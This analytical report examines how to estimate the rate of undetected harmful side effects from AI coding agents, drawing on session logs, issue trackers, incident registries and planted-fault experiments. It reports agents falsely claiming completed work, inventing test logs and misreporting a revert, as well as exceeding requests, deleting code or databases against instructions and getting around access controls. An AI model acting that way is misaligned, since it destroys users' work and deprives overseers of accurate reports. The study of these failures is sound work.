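# Estimating the rate of undetected harmful side effects in AI-assisted software work

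## What is an undetected side effect, and what is its rate a rate of?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own to complete a software task. It can complete the task correctly and still do damage, such as emptying a file, breaking an existing feature or introducing a security vulnerability. People notice some of this damage within minutes, some after months, and some never. It is hard to know how much goes unnoticed, because most evidence about software faults comes from faults that somebody noticed and recorded. Anyone estimating the rate has to decide what counts as damage, who would have to notice it and by when, and what to divide the count by.

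A program is a set of text files containing instructions for a computer, and a team keeps these files in a shared code base. To change the program, a programmer usually opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits. Before the team merges the pull request, meaning it accepts the edits into the shared code, a colleague may review the edits by reading them. The team may also run tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should, and static analysis, which automatically scans the code for known bad patterns without running it.

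Coding agents now do much of this work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how they operate. A language model produces requests to read a file, change a file or run a command. Another program carries out each request and returns the result to the model. A session can repeat this loop hundreds of times, and the agent has the same permissions on the computer as the user.

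Suppose a shop keeps its customers in one file and new sign-ups in another. The owner asks an agent for a script that adds the names and addresses of new sign-ups to the customer list and can safely run every night. The agent's script copies the names correctly, then empties the sign-up file so that the next run cannot add anyone twice. This also erases the date on which each person agreed to receive e-mail, which was stored in the same file. The tests pass because they check only the customer list. Static analysis passes too, because scripts ordinarily empty files. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks built to provoke unasked-for damage, contains a nearly identical example.

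### What counts as harm

A harmful side effect is damage from AI-assisted work that the user did not ask for, whether or not the requested task succeeded. Chen and colleagues use the narrower term "harmful success" for cases where the task succeeded. These cases are harder to notice, because an owner who receives a correct customer list has no reason to look at the sign-up file.

If a script fails to copy the names, the task has failed, but the owner has lost nothing she had before. If the script also empties the sign-up file, the loss of the dates is a side effect, while the missing names are still part of the task failure.

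The definition also excludes complaints about style. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) grades incidents from 1 to 5 and reserves the lowest grade for trivial stylistic issues with no immediate effect on operation. Chen and colleagues likewise told their human annotators to reject outcomes that had no credible consequence for safety, data or the user's control, or that the instruction explicitly requested.

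Deliberate attacks are a separate subject. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the criminal intended the harm. Published counts can include both attacks and accidents. The 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected include 158 confirmed incidents and 49 demonstrations of an attack path, so the total is not a count of accidents.

People can disagree about whether an effect counts as a harmful side effect. Some shop owners, for example, would call emptying the sign-up file sensible housekeeping. Three annotators judged 50 of the candidate tasks for Chen and colleagues, using criteria that included whether the harm was outside what the user wanted. Their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Any measured rate reflects some of this disagreement.

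### From the mistake to the record

When an agent introduces a harm, a reviewer or a test may catch it before the merge, and it is then left out of the final count. A harm that gets through is counted only if somebody later notices it, reports it somewhere that researchers can read, and attributes it to AI.

Review before merging is often light. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by their submitter, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. The person directing the agent may have read the edits on screen without leaving a record, but review by a second person is far from guaranteed.

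For harms that survive to the merge, the expected number of recorded cases is

R = M × n × r × a

where M is the number of merged harms, n is the probability that somebody notices a merged harm, r is the probability that a person who notices it reports it, and a is the probability that the report attributes it to AI. Each probability applies only to the harms that passed the stage before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company merges 30 harmful side effects in a year. People notice 30% of them, which is 9. They report half of those, or 4.5 on average, and half of the reports name AI as the source, leaving 2.25. So only about 2 of the 30 harms are recorded as AI-related, an undercount by a factor of about 13. If each harm is recorded or missed independently of the others, there is also roughly a one in ten chance that none are recorded.

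Undetected harms are not the same as unrecorded ones. Of the 30 harms, 21 were undetected, meaning nobody noticed them. Someone noticed about 7 others, but these were never recorded as AI damage. Better reporting would recover some of those 7, but it wouldn't recover any of the harms that nobody noticed.

The recorded cases alone also can't show how likely a harm is to pass each stage, so those probabilities have to be measured by other means. About 2 records are consistent with 30 harms of which 7.5% pass every stage, and equally consistent with 300 harms of which 0.75% do.

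Epidemiologists routinely estimate how many cases go undetected. A case of food poisoning enters US statistics only if the patient sees a doctor and gives a sample, and the laboratory tests for the right germ. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the confirmed cases to account for missed ones, based partly on a population survey that asks people with diarrhoea whether they sought care. The multiplier is about 39 for *Salmonella* and 52.8 for *Campylobacter*, but only 1.7 for invasive listeriosis, which is severe enough that most patients see a doctor. Even with the survey data, the estimates are uncertain. The estimate for *Campylobacter* is 1.87 million illnesses a year, with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 3.8 million.

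In software, too, the multiplier varies between harms, because conspicuous ones are more likely to be recorded. The 30 invented harms could include 10 loud ones, such as a crashed website, of which people notice 80%, and 20 quiet ones, such as the lost dates, of which they notice 5%. People would still notice 30% overall, but the true count would be 5 times the recorded count for loud harms and 80 times for quiet ones. Nearly nine in ten recorded cases would be loud. A single multiplier applied to the total would hide this difference, and the records would badly misrepresent what agents typically damage.

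Attribution is an easily overlooked source of loss. Programmers save their work in batches called commits, and some agents add a signature to the commits they make. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, point out that these signatures are optional and removable, so a "human" label means only that no known trace of an agent was found. They tried to recognise agent commits with the signatures masked. With agent commits at their real share of 5.9%, only a third of the commits their best detector flagged came from agents.

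Even when an agent's commits carry signatures, researchers can miss most of them by searching for only one kind of trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several kinds and found 850,157 commits by the agent Claude Code. Searching only for its dedicated account, the method most adoption studies rely on, recovered 3.3% of them. Voluntary disclosure is also incomplete. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found that the median quantum-computing project disclosed AI use on 0.43% of its 2026 pull requests and the median mainstream scientific project on 4.56%, and it treats these figures as a lower bound on actual use.

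Missing attribution distorts a rate less than a count if the same gap affects both the numerator and the denominator. If a researcher counts harmful side effects only in signed changes and divides by the number of signed changes, the unsigned ones drop out of both. The rate is then sound as long as signed and unsigned changes are equally harmful, an assumption that needs checking. If the researcher instead divides public reports that name AI by a vendor's total number of sessions, missing attribution lowers the numerator but not the denominator.

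### Rate per what?

Suppose the same invented company merged its 30 harms in agent-written changes, while programmers working without AI produced a smaller amount of work containing 10 harms. Agent changes average 200 lines and human changes average 50. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) found a similar ratio in the files that configure cloud computers, where agent pull requests were about four times larger than human ones.

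| Unit (all numbers invented) | Agent work | Rate, 30 harms | Human work | Rate, 10 harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 1,500 | 2% | none | none |
| Task run | 2,500 | 1.2% | none | none |
| Merged change | 1,000 | 3% | 500 | 2% |
| Line of code | 200,000 | 0.15 per 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.4 per 1,000 |
| Project-month | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.17 |

Agents have a higher rate of undetected side effects than people per merged change, but a lower rate per line. Their rate per project-month is three times as high, partly because they produce twice as many changes. All three comparisons are correct. A reviewer deciding how carefully to read the next pull request needs the rate per change. Someone responsible for the whole system needs the rate per project-month, because a tool that doubles the number of changes doubles the total harm even if each change is no riskier. The rate per line is the easiest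 to lower artificially, since padding the code reduces it.

The table counts every merged harm, detected or not. Counting only undetected harms lowers the agent numerator from 30 to 21 and the rate per merged change from 3% to 2.1%.

Readers often compare published rates directly, even though the rates use different units. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks, which is a rate per task run in a test. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, which is a rate per merged change. A rate per merged change leaves out damage that never enters a pull request, such as an agent erasing personal files on the user's own machine.

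Dividing by completed tasks instead of all tasks can reverse a ranking of models. On the tasks of Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5-Pro completed the task and caused the harm in 53.7% of all tasks, compared with 56.2% for Claude Opus 5. Among completed tasks only, the rates were 60.2% and 57.7%, because GPT-5.5-Pro completed fewer tasks. Both gaps are smaller than the statistical error, so neither model is clearly safer. The tasks were also chosen because they provoke harm, so the rates are weak evidence of how often harm occurs in everyday work.

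A "merged change" can also be either a pull request or a direct commit. Rates per pull request and per commit may describe different products, because some agents work mostly through pull requests and others mostly through direct commits. Khosravani and Mockus found that counting pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters that show up in commits, while counting commits misses essentially all adopters of Codex, OpenAI's agent.

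### Undetected by when

A harm is undetected if no user, reviewer or maintainer has noticed it by a stated date. The definition needs a date because a harm may be noticed later. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that set up a $375-a-month cloud database for a tiny dataset. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. This harm would count as undetected in a study that ended in the fifth month, but not in one that ended in the seventh.

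Newer changes have had less time for problems to appear, so a comparison that ignores this difference can make the newest agent look safest. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore tracked every change for the same 30 days and dropped any that merged too late to be followed that long. This excluded 67 of their 130 pull requests from Claude Code.

At any given date, some faults have not yet done any damage. In standard computer science terminology, set out by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), a fault is dormant until it causes an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system. A failure occurs only when the service that users receive goes wrong. The fault in the shop's script is dormant between the merge and the first nightly run. After that run the dates are gone, and the harm has occurred whether or not anyone knows.

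Suppose the script also made the customer list readable by every account on the shop's computer. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets something from outside do harm. The harm is latent, because no customer has suffered yet and an intruder may never come. A code audit will count latent harm, while user complaints will mostly describe realised harm, so a high rate from audits and a low one from complaints can both be right. Adding the two kinds together without saying so produces a number that measures neither faults nor losses.

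### Compared with whom?

People also empty files by accident. If programmers making the same 1,000 changes without AI would have merged 20 harmful side effects, the company can attribute only 10 of the agents' 30 to using AI. All 30 matter when deciding how much checking to do, but the extra 10 are the relevant number when deciding whether to go back to human work.

Studies comparing agents with humans don't always find a difference. Barrak and colleagues matched 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same projects and looked for configuration choices that tend to waste computing resources. Agents introduced at least one in 10.4% of pull requests, and humans in 10.3%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did find that 3.68% of agent merges needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human merges. Within the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times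 as high for agent merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Comparing how often agent and human code gets fixed still compares only the harms people noticed. If the two bodies of code contain equally many harms, but maintainers notice 30% of those in agent code and 20% of those in human code, the agents will appear 1.5 times as harmful. Weaker scrutiny of agent code would bias the comparison the other way. Unlabelled agent work also distorts the comparison because it is counted as human. After excluding automation bots and openly labelled agents, Barrak and colleagues found agent traces in 12.3% of the remaining pull requests, which would otherwise have passed as human. If agents do cause more harm, this mixing makes the difference look smaller than it is.

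## What do user reports capture, and what do they leave out?

Most public evidence of damage by coding agents comes from users who complained. Some complain to the agent in the middle of a session, some to the vendor on a public issue tracker, and a few in a blog post or to a journalist. Researchers have collected many complaints of each kind. These collections include only harm that somebody noticed, so they can't give the rate of undetected harm. How serious the damage appears also varies widely between collections, probably because complaining takes far more effort through some channels than others.

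### Complaints typed during a session

Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). Of these, 14,789 were chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and placed in public GitHub repositories. The other 5,785 were from developers who had agreed to public logging, and came from an early release of the dataset presented in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026).

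A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and recorded every breakdown it found between developer and agent, with supporting quotations. It produced 29,896 records, then checked whether the quotations supported each one and kept 16,118. Two experts read 200 of the kept records and judged 93% genuine (95% interval 89% to 96%). Annotators also rated how completely the extraction had covered 30 sessions, and the average score was 1.77 out of 2.

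The list is therefore accurate and fairly complete for the narrow set of failures it was meant to cover. Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the log. If the shop owner from the earlier example never looks at her sign-up file, she has no reason to object, and her session adds nothing to the count.

This rule removed about 5,350 of the 13,778 records that the second check threw out. These records criticised something the agent had done, although no developer had objected to it. Roughly 2,060 of them concerned actions that nobody had requested. Most may well have been harmless, since the extracting model tended to flag departures from its own standard of good behaviour. Dropping them makes sense for a study of friction between developers and agents, but an undetected side effect that left a trace in the log would be among the records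 without an objection.

| Form of failure | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Adding endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages |
| Misreporting the agent's own work | 22.6% | Declaring a feature complete when it fails on use |
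| Faulty code | 17.8% | Adding a test that expects the wrong result |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Blaming old settings for errors in the current code |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | Changing a slide's format when asked only to explain it |
| Malformed commands | 2.9% | Using syntax that the user's terminal rejects |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can take several forms. Many of these episodes are also failures at the requested task, so the total of 16,118 is not a count of harmful side effects. The episodes closest to harmful side effects are those in which the AI went beyond the request and some of those in which it violated instructions.

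By the study's labels, the only harm in 90.5% of episodes was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% did easily reversible damage to the code or another system, and 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, a developer wanted help with password-free login, and the agent's changes destroyed existing users' data. The severity labels are less reliable than the list of episodes. When two experts labelled 100 records, the model's severity label matched their agreed answer only 64% of the time, and the experts' first answers matched each other 71% of the time.

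### Why the 90.5% does not carry over to unnoticed failures

Developers spend effort correcting a mistake only after they notice it. If an unnoticed mistake does harm, the harm has to be something other than this effort, such as lost data or a security hole. The 90.5% therefore doesn't show that agents' mistakes rarely do real damage.

Noticing a mistake can also prevent damage. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a file that the developer wanted to keep. If she objects at once, she only has to type a sentence, but if she misses the proposal, the file is gone. The severity class of the same mistake therefore depends on whether she was paying attention. Tang and colleagues make a similar point when they warn against reading their result as proof that agents are safe, since developers were putting in the effort to deal with mistakes before they could spread.

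Damage could be much more common among unnoticed mistakes than among noticed ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents make 1,000 mistakes. Of these, 800 are misunderstandings that leave the project intact, and developers notice 90% of them. The other 200 damage the project, and developers notice 40% of them. Developers then notice 720 misunderstandings and 80 damaging mistakes, so 90% of the noticed mistakes waste only effort. Of the 200 unnoticed mistakes, 120 (60%) are damaging. Different noticing rates could produce the same 90% with a much lower share of damage among the unnoticed mistakes, and session logs alone aren't enough to tell which case is real.

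The same problem affects comparisons within the study. Tang and colleagues found 13.2 episodes per 100 turns when developers used an agent inside a code editor and 5.1 when they used one from the command line, where they tend to delegate larger tasks. The command-line rate may be lower because the agents make fewer mistakes per turn or because developers watch them less closely. Noticed damage reached systems outside the project in 7.8% of command-line cases, compared with 1.6% of editor cases.

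### How much pushback is really about faults?

SWE-chat has grown since Tang and colleagues used it. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Baumann and colleagues give a combined share of 50.2%.

The amount of pushback is much higher than the number of faults. Pushback includes corrections, and the labelling instructions count a change of requirements halfway through as a correction. A user who later decides to skip the tests has pushed back, although the agent did nothing wrong. The labels also contain errors. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, the model correctly separated pushback from ordinary prompts 79% of the time.

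Tang and colleagues' figure of 5.1 episodes per 100 command-line turns draws largely on the same source, SWE-chat, which supplied more than two thirds of their command-line sessions. The pushback figure is about nine times higher. Part of the gap arises because one episode can include several objections, but much of it probably comes from the stricter definition, so a quoted complaint rate for coding agents should come with its definition.

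For a case to enter either study, the developer had to notice the problem before the session ended, care enough to write about it, and make their sessions public. SWE-chat also omits sessions in which the developer gave up on the agent's output entirely, because its logging tool saves a session only when the developer commits some work. Baumann and colleagues calculate that their average success score of 73.2 out of 100 would fall to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had ended this way and scored zero.

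### Complaints to the vendor and to the public

To report harm on an issue tracker, a user has to notice the damage, blame the tool for it, believe that the vendor should know, and write a description that a stranger can follow. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from the trackers of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which ones concerned safety, which left 789 candidates, and three people read those and confirmed 547. That count leaves out any harm that users didn't report and any genuine cases that the models voted out.

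The 547 reports are far more serious than the complaints in session logs. Al Hasan and Biswas graded 326 of them (60%) as high or critical, and 170 involved data loss. In one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session. The 60% isn't directly comparable with the 0.07% of session episodes that were hard to reverse, because the grading scales differ and "high" includes damage that people can repair with a lot of work. But the difference in scales is unlikely to explain a gap this large. It's more likely that users settle small problems in the chat and report large ones to the vendor.

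Of the 16,586 issues, 547 (3.3%) describe a safety failure. The others are mostly things like setup errors and feature requests, so 3.3% is not a failure rate. Al Hasan and Biswas caution that their distributions describe reported incidents, not failures per task.

Incident registries have even stricter requirements. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' blogs, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to reach 487 records. Each record needs a public source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it, so someone had to notice the event and think it worth publishing, and the page had to be online when the researchers looked. They set aside 52 leads because the page was not online.

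The registry covers AI agents in general, and most of its records are not accidents. Only 184 involve harm to a real party. Researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities account for 285 records, only 5 of which involve harm. Failures with no attacker account for 92 records, 87 of which involve real harm. Many of the 92 concern physical machines or people who acted on an AI's output, and only 38 involve a generative AI system that took the action itself.

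### Which way each bias pushes

User reports undercount faults that are hard to see, especially silent faults, which trigger no error message, failed test or other visible warning. A user quickly notices a broken page, but not a database that now accepts commands from strangers. When Baumann and colleagues grouped prompts by topic, pushback reached 74% for work on user interfaces, compared with about 46% overall. Visibility is one plausible reason for the difference, though people also have strong tastes about how a page should look. Measuring how much users miss requires experiments in which the researchers know where the faults are.

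**Severity** makes people more likely to report a harm they have noticed, so reports undercount minor harms and raise the average seriousness. It doesn't make them more likely to notice the harm in the first place. A customer list that every account on a computer can read is a serious problem, but its owner is no more likely to notice it for that reason.

**Delayed discovery** lowers the count of reported harms, especially for new tools. The developer who learned of an oversized cloud database from a bill six months later could still file an issue, but the original session's log could not have recorded that discovery. The registry stops at 5 September 2026, which left little time for people to discover and report damage that agents did that summer.

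**User expertise** can affect both how many faults occur and how many get reported. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters, and the most common type among them is what Baumann and colleagues call the expert nitpicker, who keeps a stable goal and corrects details precisely. Experts presumably notice a larger share of faults than other users do, so their complaint rate would overstate what ordinary users report. They may also write clearer instructions or set harder tasks, so it isn't clear whether their agents make more mistakes or fewer. Damage to beginners is the most likely to go unreported. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users for *Feedback by Design*, and several of the five inexperienced ones didn't know that they could give the chatbot feedback.

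**Publicity** makes whatever people are already watching overrepresented in the record. Among the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 75 trace first to a single security researcher's site. Excluding those 75 raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues also note that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, so a vendor can look worse by being more open. They disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. Public vulnerability records have a similar problem because they depend on specialists looking for security flaws.

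The effort of reporting lowers the count, particularly for harms that are hard to describe. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, only 3.89% of which contained any feedback. Their interviewees struggled to keep the chatbot on the goal, check its output, put the problem into words and give enough detail. Most were not talking about code, and the SWE-chat figures suggest that programmers object far more readily. But typing "that's still broken" to an agent is much easier than writing a report that a vendor can investigate.

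**Silent repair** makes user reports undercount the failures that users notice. Six of the 16 interviewees described accepting a poor answer and finishing the job by hand. This may be common. In the cases where Baumann and colleagues could trace agent-written code to a commit, users had deleted 29.8% of the code before committing. In 92 of a sample of 100 deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in any form. People delete code for many reasons, so this is not a fault rate. Tang and colleagues expect their data to under-represent small coding errors because developers can fix them in the editor without mentioning them. Users have detected the harms they repair this way, so these harms don't count as undetected even though they go unrecorded.

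**Missing denominators** make it impossible to tell whether a count is high or low, though they don't bias it in either direction. If 547 reports came from a million tasks, the reporting rate would be a thousand times higher than if they came from a billion. A rise in reports may only mean that more people use the tools. Kumar and colleagues point to the same problem in aviation, where NASA warns that reports to its voluntary incident reporting system can't give the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

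The session study found 1,372 episodes with damage to code or other systems, or 6.7 per 100 sessions. This is a usable rate of damage that developers noticed and objected to, among those who publish their sessions. It is not a rate of harmful side effects, because it includes broken code from the requested task.

Several other errors inflate the counts. Users sometimes blame an agent for their own mistakes. Based on the experts' check, about 7% of the session episodes are probably not genuine. Session logs also include mistakes that the developer corrected long before any merge. At least one of the 547 GitHub incidents appears to be a near miss, in which the agent planned to replace a working login system but had not yet done so. These errors add false or harmless cases, while the undercount leaves out real harms. There is no reason to expect the two to be the same size, so we can't assume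 they cancel out.

### When the agent's own account is wrong

A user who doesn't read the code often relies on the agent's summary. If the summary is wrong, the user may stop looking for problems. Inaccurate self-reports make up 22.6% of the session episodes, or about 3,640 cases. In one, a developer asked an agent to verify item by item that a feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but the developer's next message reported an error caused by a missing database column that the feature needed.

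In all of these cases the developer found out, often because something failed straight away. A false claim about something the developer never tried would not be in the data. Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes per turn fell. Agents may have improved faster at coding than at reporting, but a change in which failures developers notice could produce the same trend.

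In the GitHub issues, Al Hasan and Biswas found 86 incidents in which an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and 53 in which it produced false evidence, such as an invented test log. One user told an agent to undo a forbidden change to a configuration file. The agent reported that it had done so and that no differences remained, but the change was still there.

Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on the definition. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the Transluce Docent Team that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues report 3,640 episodes, or about 18 per 100 sessions, although one session can contain several. Neither number measures the share of agents' summaries that are wrong.

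A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. An omission is harder to catch than a false claim because the user can't find it by checking what the summary says. The agent in the shop example could truthfully report that its script copies every new sign-up to the customer list, and the owner would have no reason to ask about the other file. False claims and omissions both lower the number of harms that users report, probably most among people who rely on summaries because they can't read the code.

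### What reports are good for

Reports are the best way to discover kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for. Al Hasan and Biswas compared their 547 incidents with 185 research papers on the safety of AI-written code. Destructive operations, such as deleting a user's files, appeared in 134 incidents, and agents getting around access controls appeared in 100. Neither appeared in any of the papers. A researcher who designed tests from that literature alone would have left out two of the three most frequently reported failures.

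Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every InjecAgent case begins with an attacker planting instructions, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a live database during routine work. A coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted one that way in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

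Reports also record consequences that are difficult to reproduce in a test. A test can show that an agent deleted a file, but a user has to report that the file held weeks of work, that there was no backup, or that customers lost access to their accounts. These details help in deciding which harms are worth preventing. One well-documented report is also enough to prove that a harm can happen, although reports can't establish how often it happens without anyone noticing.

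## How often do developers notice a fault that gives no warning?

Researchers can plant faults in code and count how many go unnoticed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks, and controlled what the agent delivered. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a silent fault, which broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

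Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39% (95% interval roughly 29% to 51%). Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but give no catch rate for them. Such a rate would mean little, because participants could not hand over a task until its checks passed.

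| Task | Silent fault | Caught | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the request listed first instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
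| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

### Finding the refund fault

In the last task, approved charges add to a member's total, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. If a member paid $40 and got $40 back, the code gave a total of $40 instead of $0.

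A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the fault, and so would a careful reading of the line that handles refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and a test with a cancelled charge would not, because the code handles cancellations correctly.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 they did only something generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in 5 of these they didn't realise what it meant, and in another 4 they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. If recognised but unfixed faults count as detected, the detection rate rises slightly, to at least 42%.

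### Confidence and detection

Participants' confidence was nearly the same for every task. Their average rating was 4.08 out of 5 on the class-times task, where one person in twelve caught the fault, and 3.83 on the tags task, where half did. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence 4 or 5.

Time spent on a task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although part of the extra time presumably went into repairing the fault.

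*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar pattern among 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 49% of incorrect AI-written assertions as incorrect, but they also rejected 26% of the correct ones, so they could only weakly tell the two apart. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions raised confidence from 3.99 (with no explanation) to 4.25 but did not improve accuracy.

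Concern about overconfidence goes back to *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 47 people, 85% of them students, did security-related tasks, and 33 of them could use an early OpenAI code model. Those 33 wrote less secure code than the others on four of five tasks, but on average rated their answers as more secure on all five. Across all tasks combined, the difference in security was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.056).

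Later experiments have not confirmed that AI makes people's code less secure. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues recruited 159 developers, mostly freelancers, and found no significant difference in security between code written with and without Google's Gemini. Developers with more programming experience did write more secure code. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues had 44 professionals complete one task with GitHub's Copilot and another without it. None of the solutions they analysed was fully secure, although the developers knew security would be evaluated.

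Overconfidence reappeared, with and without AI. The professionals in the study by Mousavi and colleagues said their solution was insecure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments. Three of these were with Copilot and 8 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. People seem to be poor at noticing faults that give no warning, whoever wrote the code. A survey asking developers whether their merged code is sound therefore can't replace a check of the code.

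### Why one detection rate is not enough

The catch rate in the Python tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Each figure is imprecise because about twelve people did each task, but the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest rates (roughly 0% to 38%, and 43% to 95%) don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Kaufman and Murali saw a similar spread among five functions they examined more closely, where between 10% and 82% of programmers spotted the incorrect assertion.

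There is therefore no single human detection rate. The overall 39% depends on which six faults the researchers planted, and a different selection could have produced 15% or 70%.

A single multiplier is therefore misleading here, as it was for the loud and quiet harms in the first section. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents introduce 108 faults like the one in the class-times task and 12 like the refund fault. At the measured catch rates, developers would notice 9 of each, so the records would show 18 faults, split evenly between the two kinds. An analyst who assumed that all the faults were split evenly would use the average catch rate of about 42% and estimate 43 faults in total, when there were actually 120.

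Using a separate multiplier for each kind of fault gives the right answer here: 9 × 12 for the class-times faults plus 9 ÷ 0.75 for the refund faults. But the multiplier of 12 is based on only one of twelve people noticing the fault. Given the interval around that 8%, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 3 to several hundred. If nobody ever notices a certain kind of fault, there are no records of it to multiply.

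### From short tasks to professional review

The experiment made faults easier to catch than they are at work. Participants had one short function to examine and a written list of everything it should do. Two thirds of the tasks contained a fault, which is probably far more than a professional reviewer expects. After three tasks, participants also saw how their solutions had performed, and their catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks in the second round were better targeted but no more frequent. The 28% figure may be closer to the catch rate in ordinary work, where people rarely learn what they missed.

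The planted faults were also errors in the requested function, so they broke a requirement that participants could look up. Many harmful side effects break no written requirement. For example, the shop owner's request did not cover the dates in the sign-up file, so someone checking the script against the request could approve it without thinking about the dates.

Other features of the experiment probably lowered the catch rate. The participants had no stake in the product, and one said they would have checked more in a high-stakes task. Only 7 of the 36 called themselves advanced Python programmers. Those seven caught 57% of the silent faults, while the six beginners caught 17%, so experienced professionals might do better than the average participant. However, Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experience improved accuracy.

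The catch rate may also depend on what the agent did just before. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the result is preliminary. If it holds up, an agent that seldom fails visibly would get less scrutiny, and a larger share of its remaining faults would go unnoticed.

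The experiment ended when the participant handed over the code. In practice, a second reviewer, a larger set of tests or a customer may still find the fault. The catch rate therefore helps determine M in the formula from the first section, the number of merged harms, but it doesn't give n, the probability that somebody notices a harm after the merge. The catch rate and n can differ a lot for the same fault. Only one participant caught the class-times fault, but a gym would probably notice it soon after its timetable started showing two classes as one.

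### How much agent code does anyone review?

Reviewers can only catch faults in changes that they read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review by anyone, human or AI. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite this figure as the share with no recorded human review. Only AI agents had reviewed another 22.7%, and their recall, meaning the share of real faults they find, has to be measured separately. In total, 84% of the pull requests showed no human participation.

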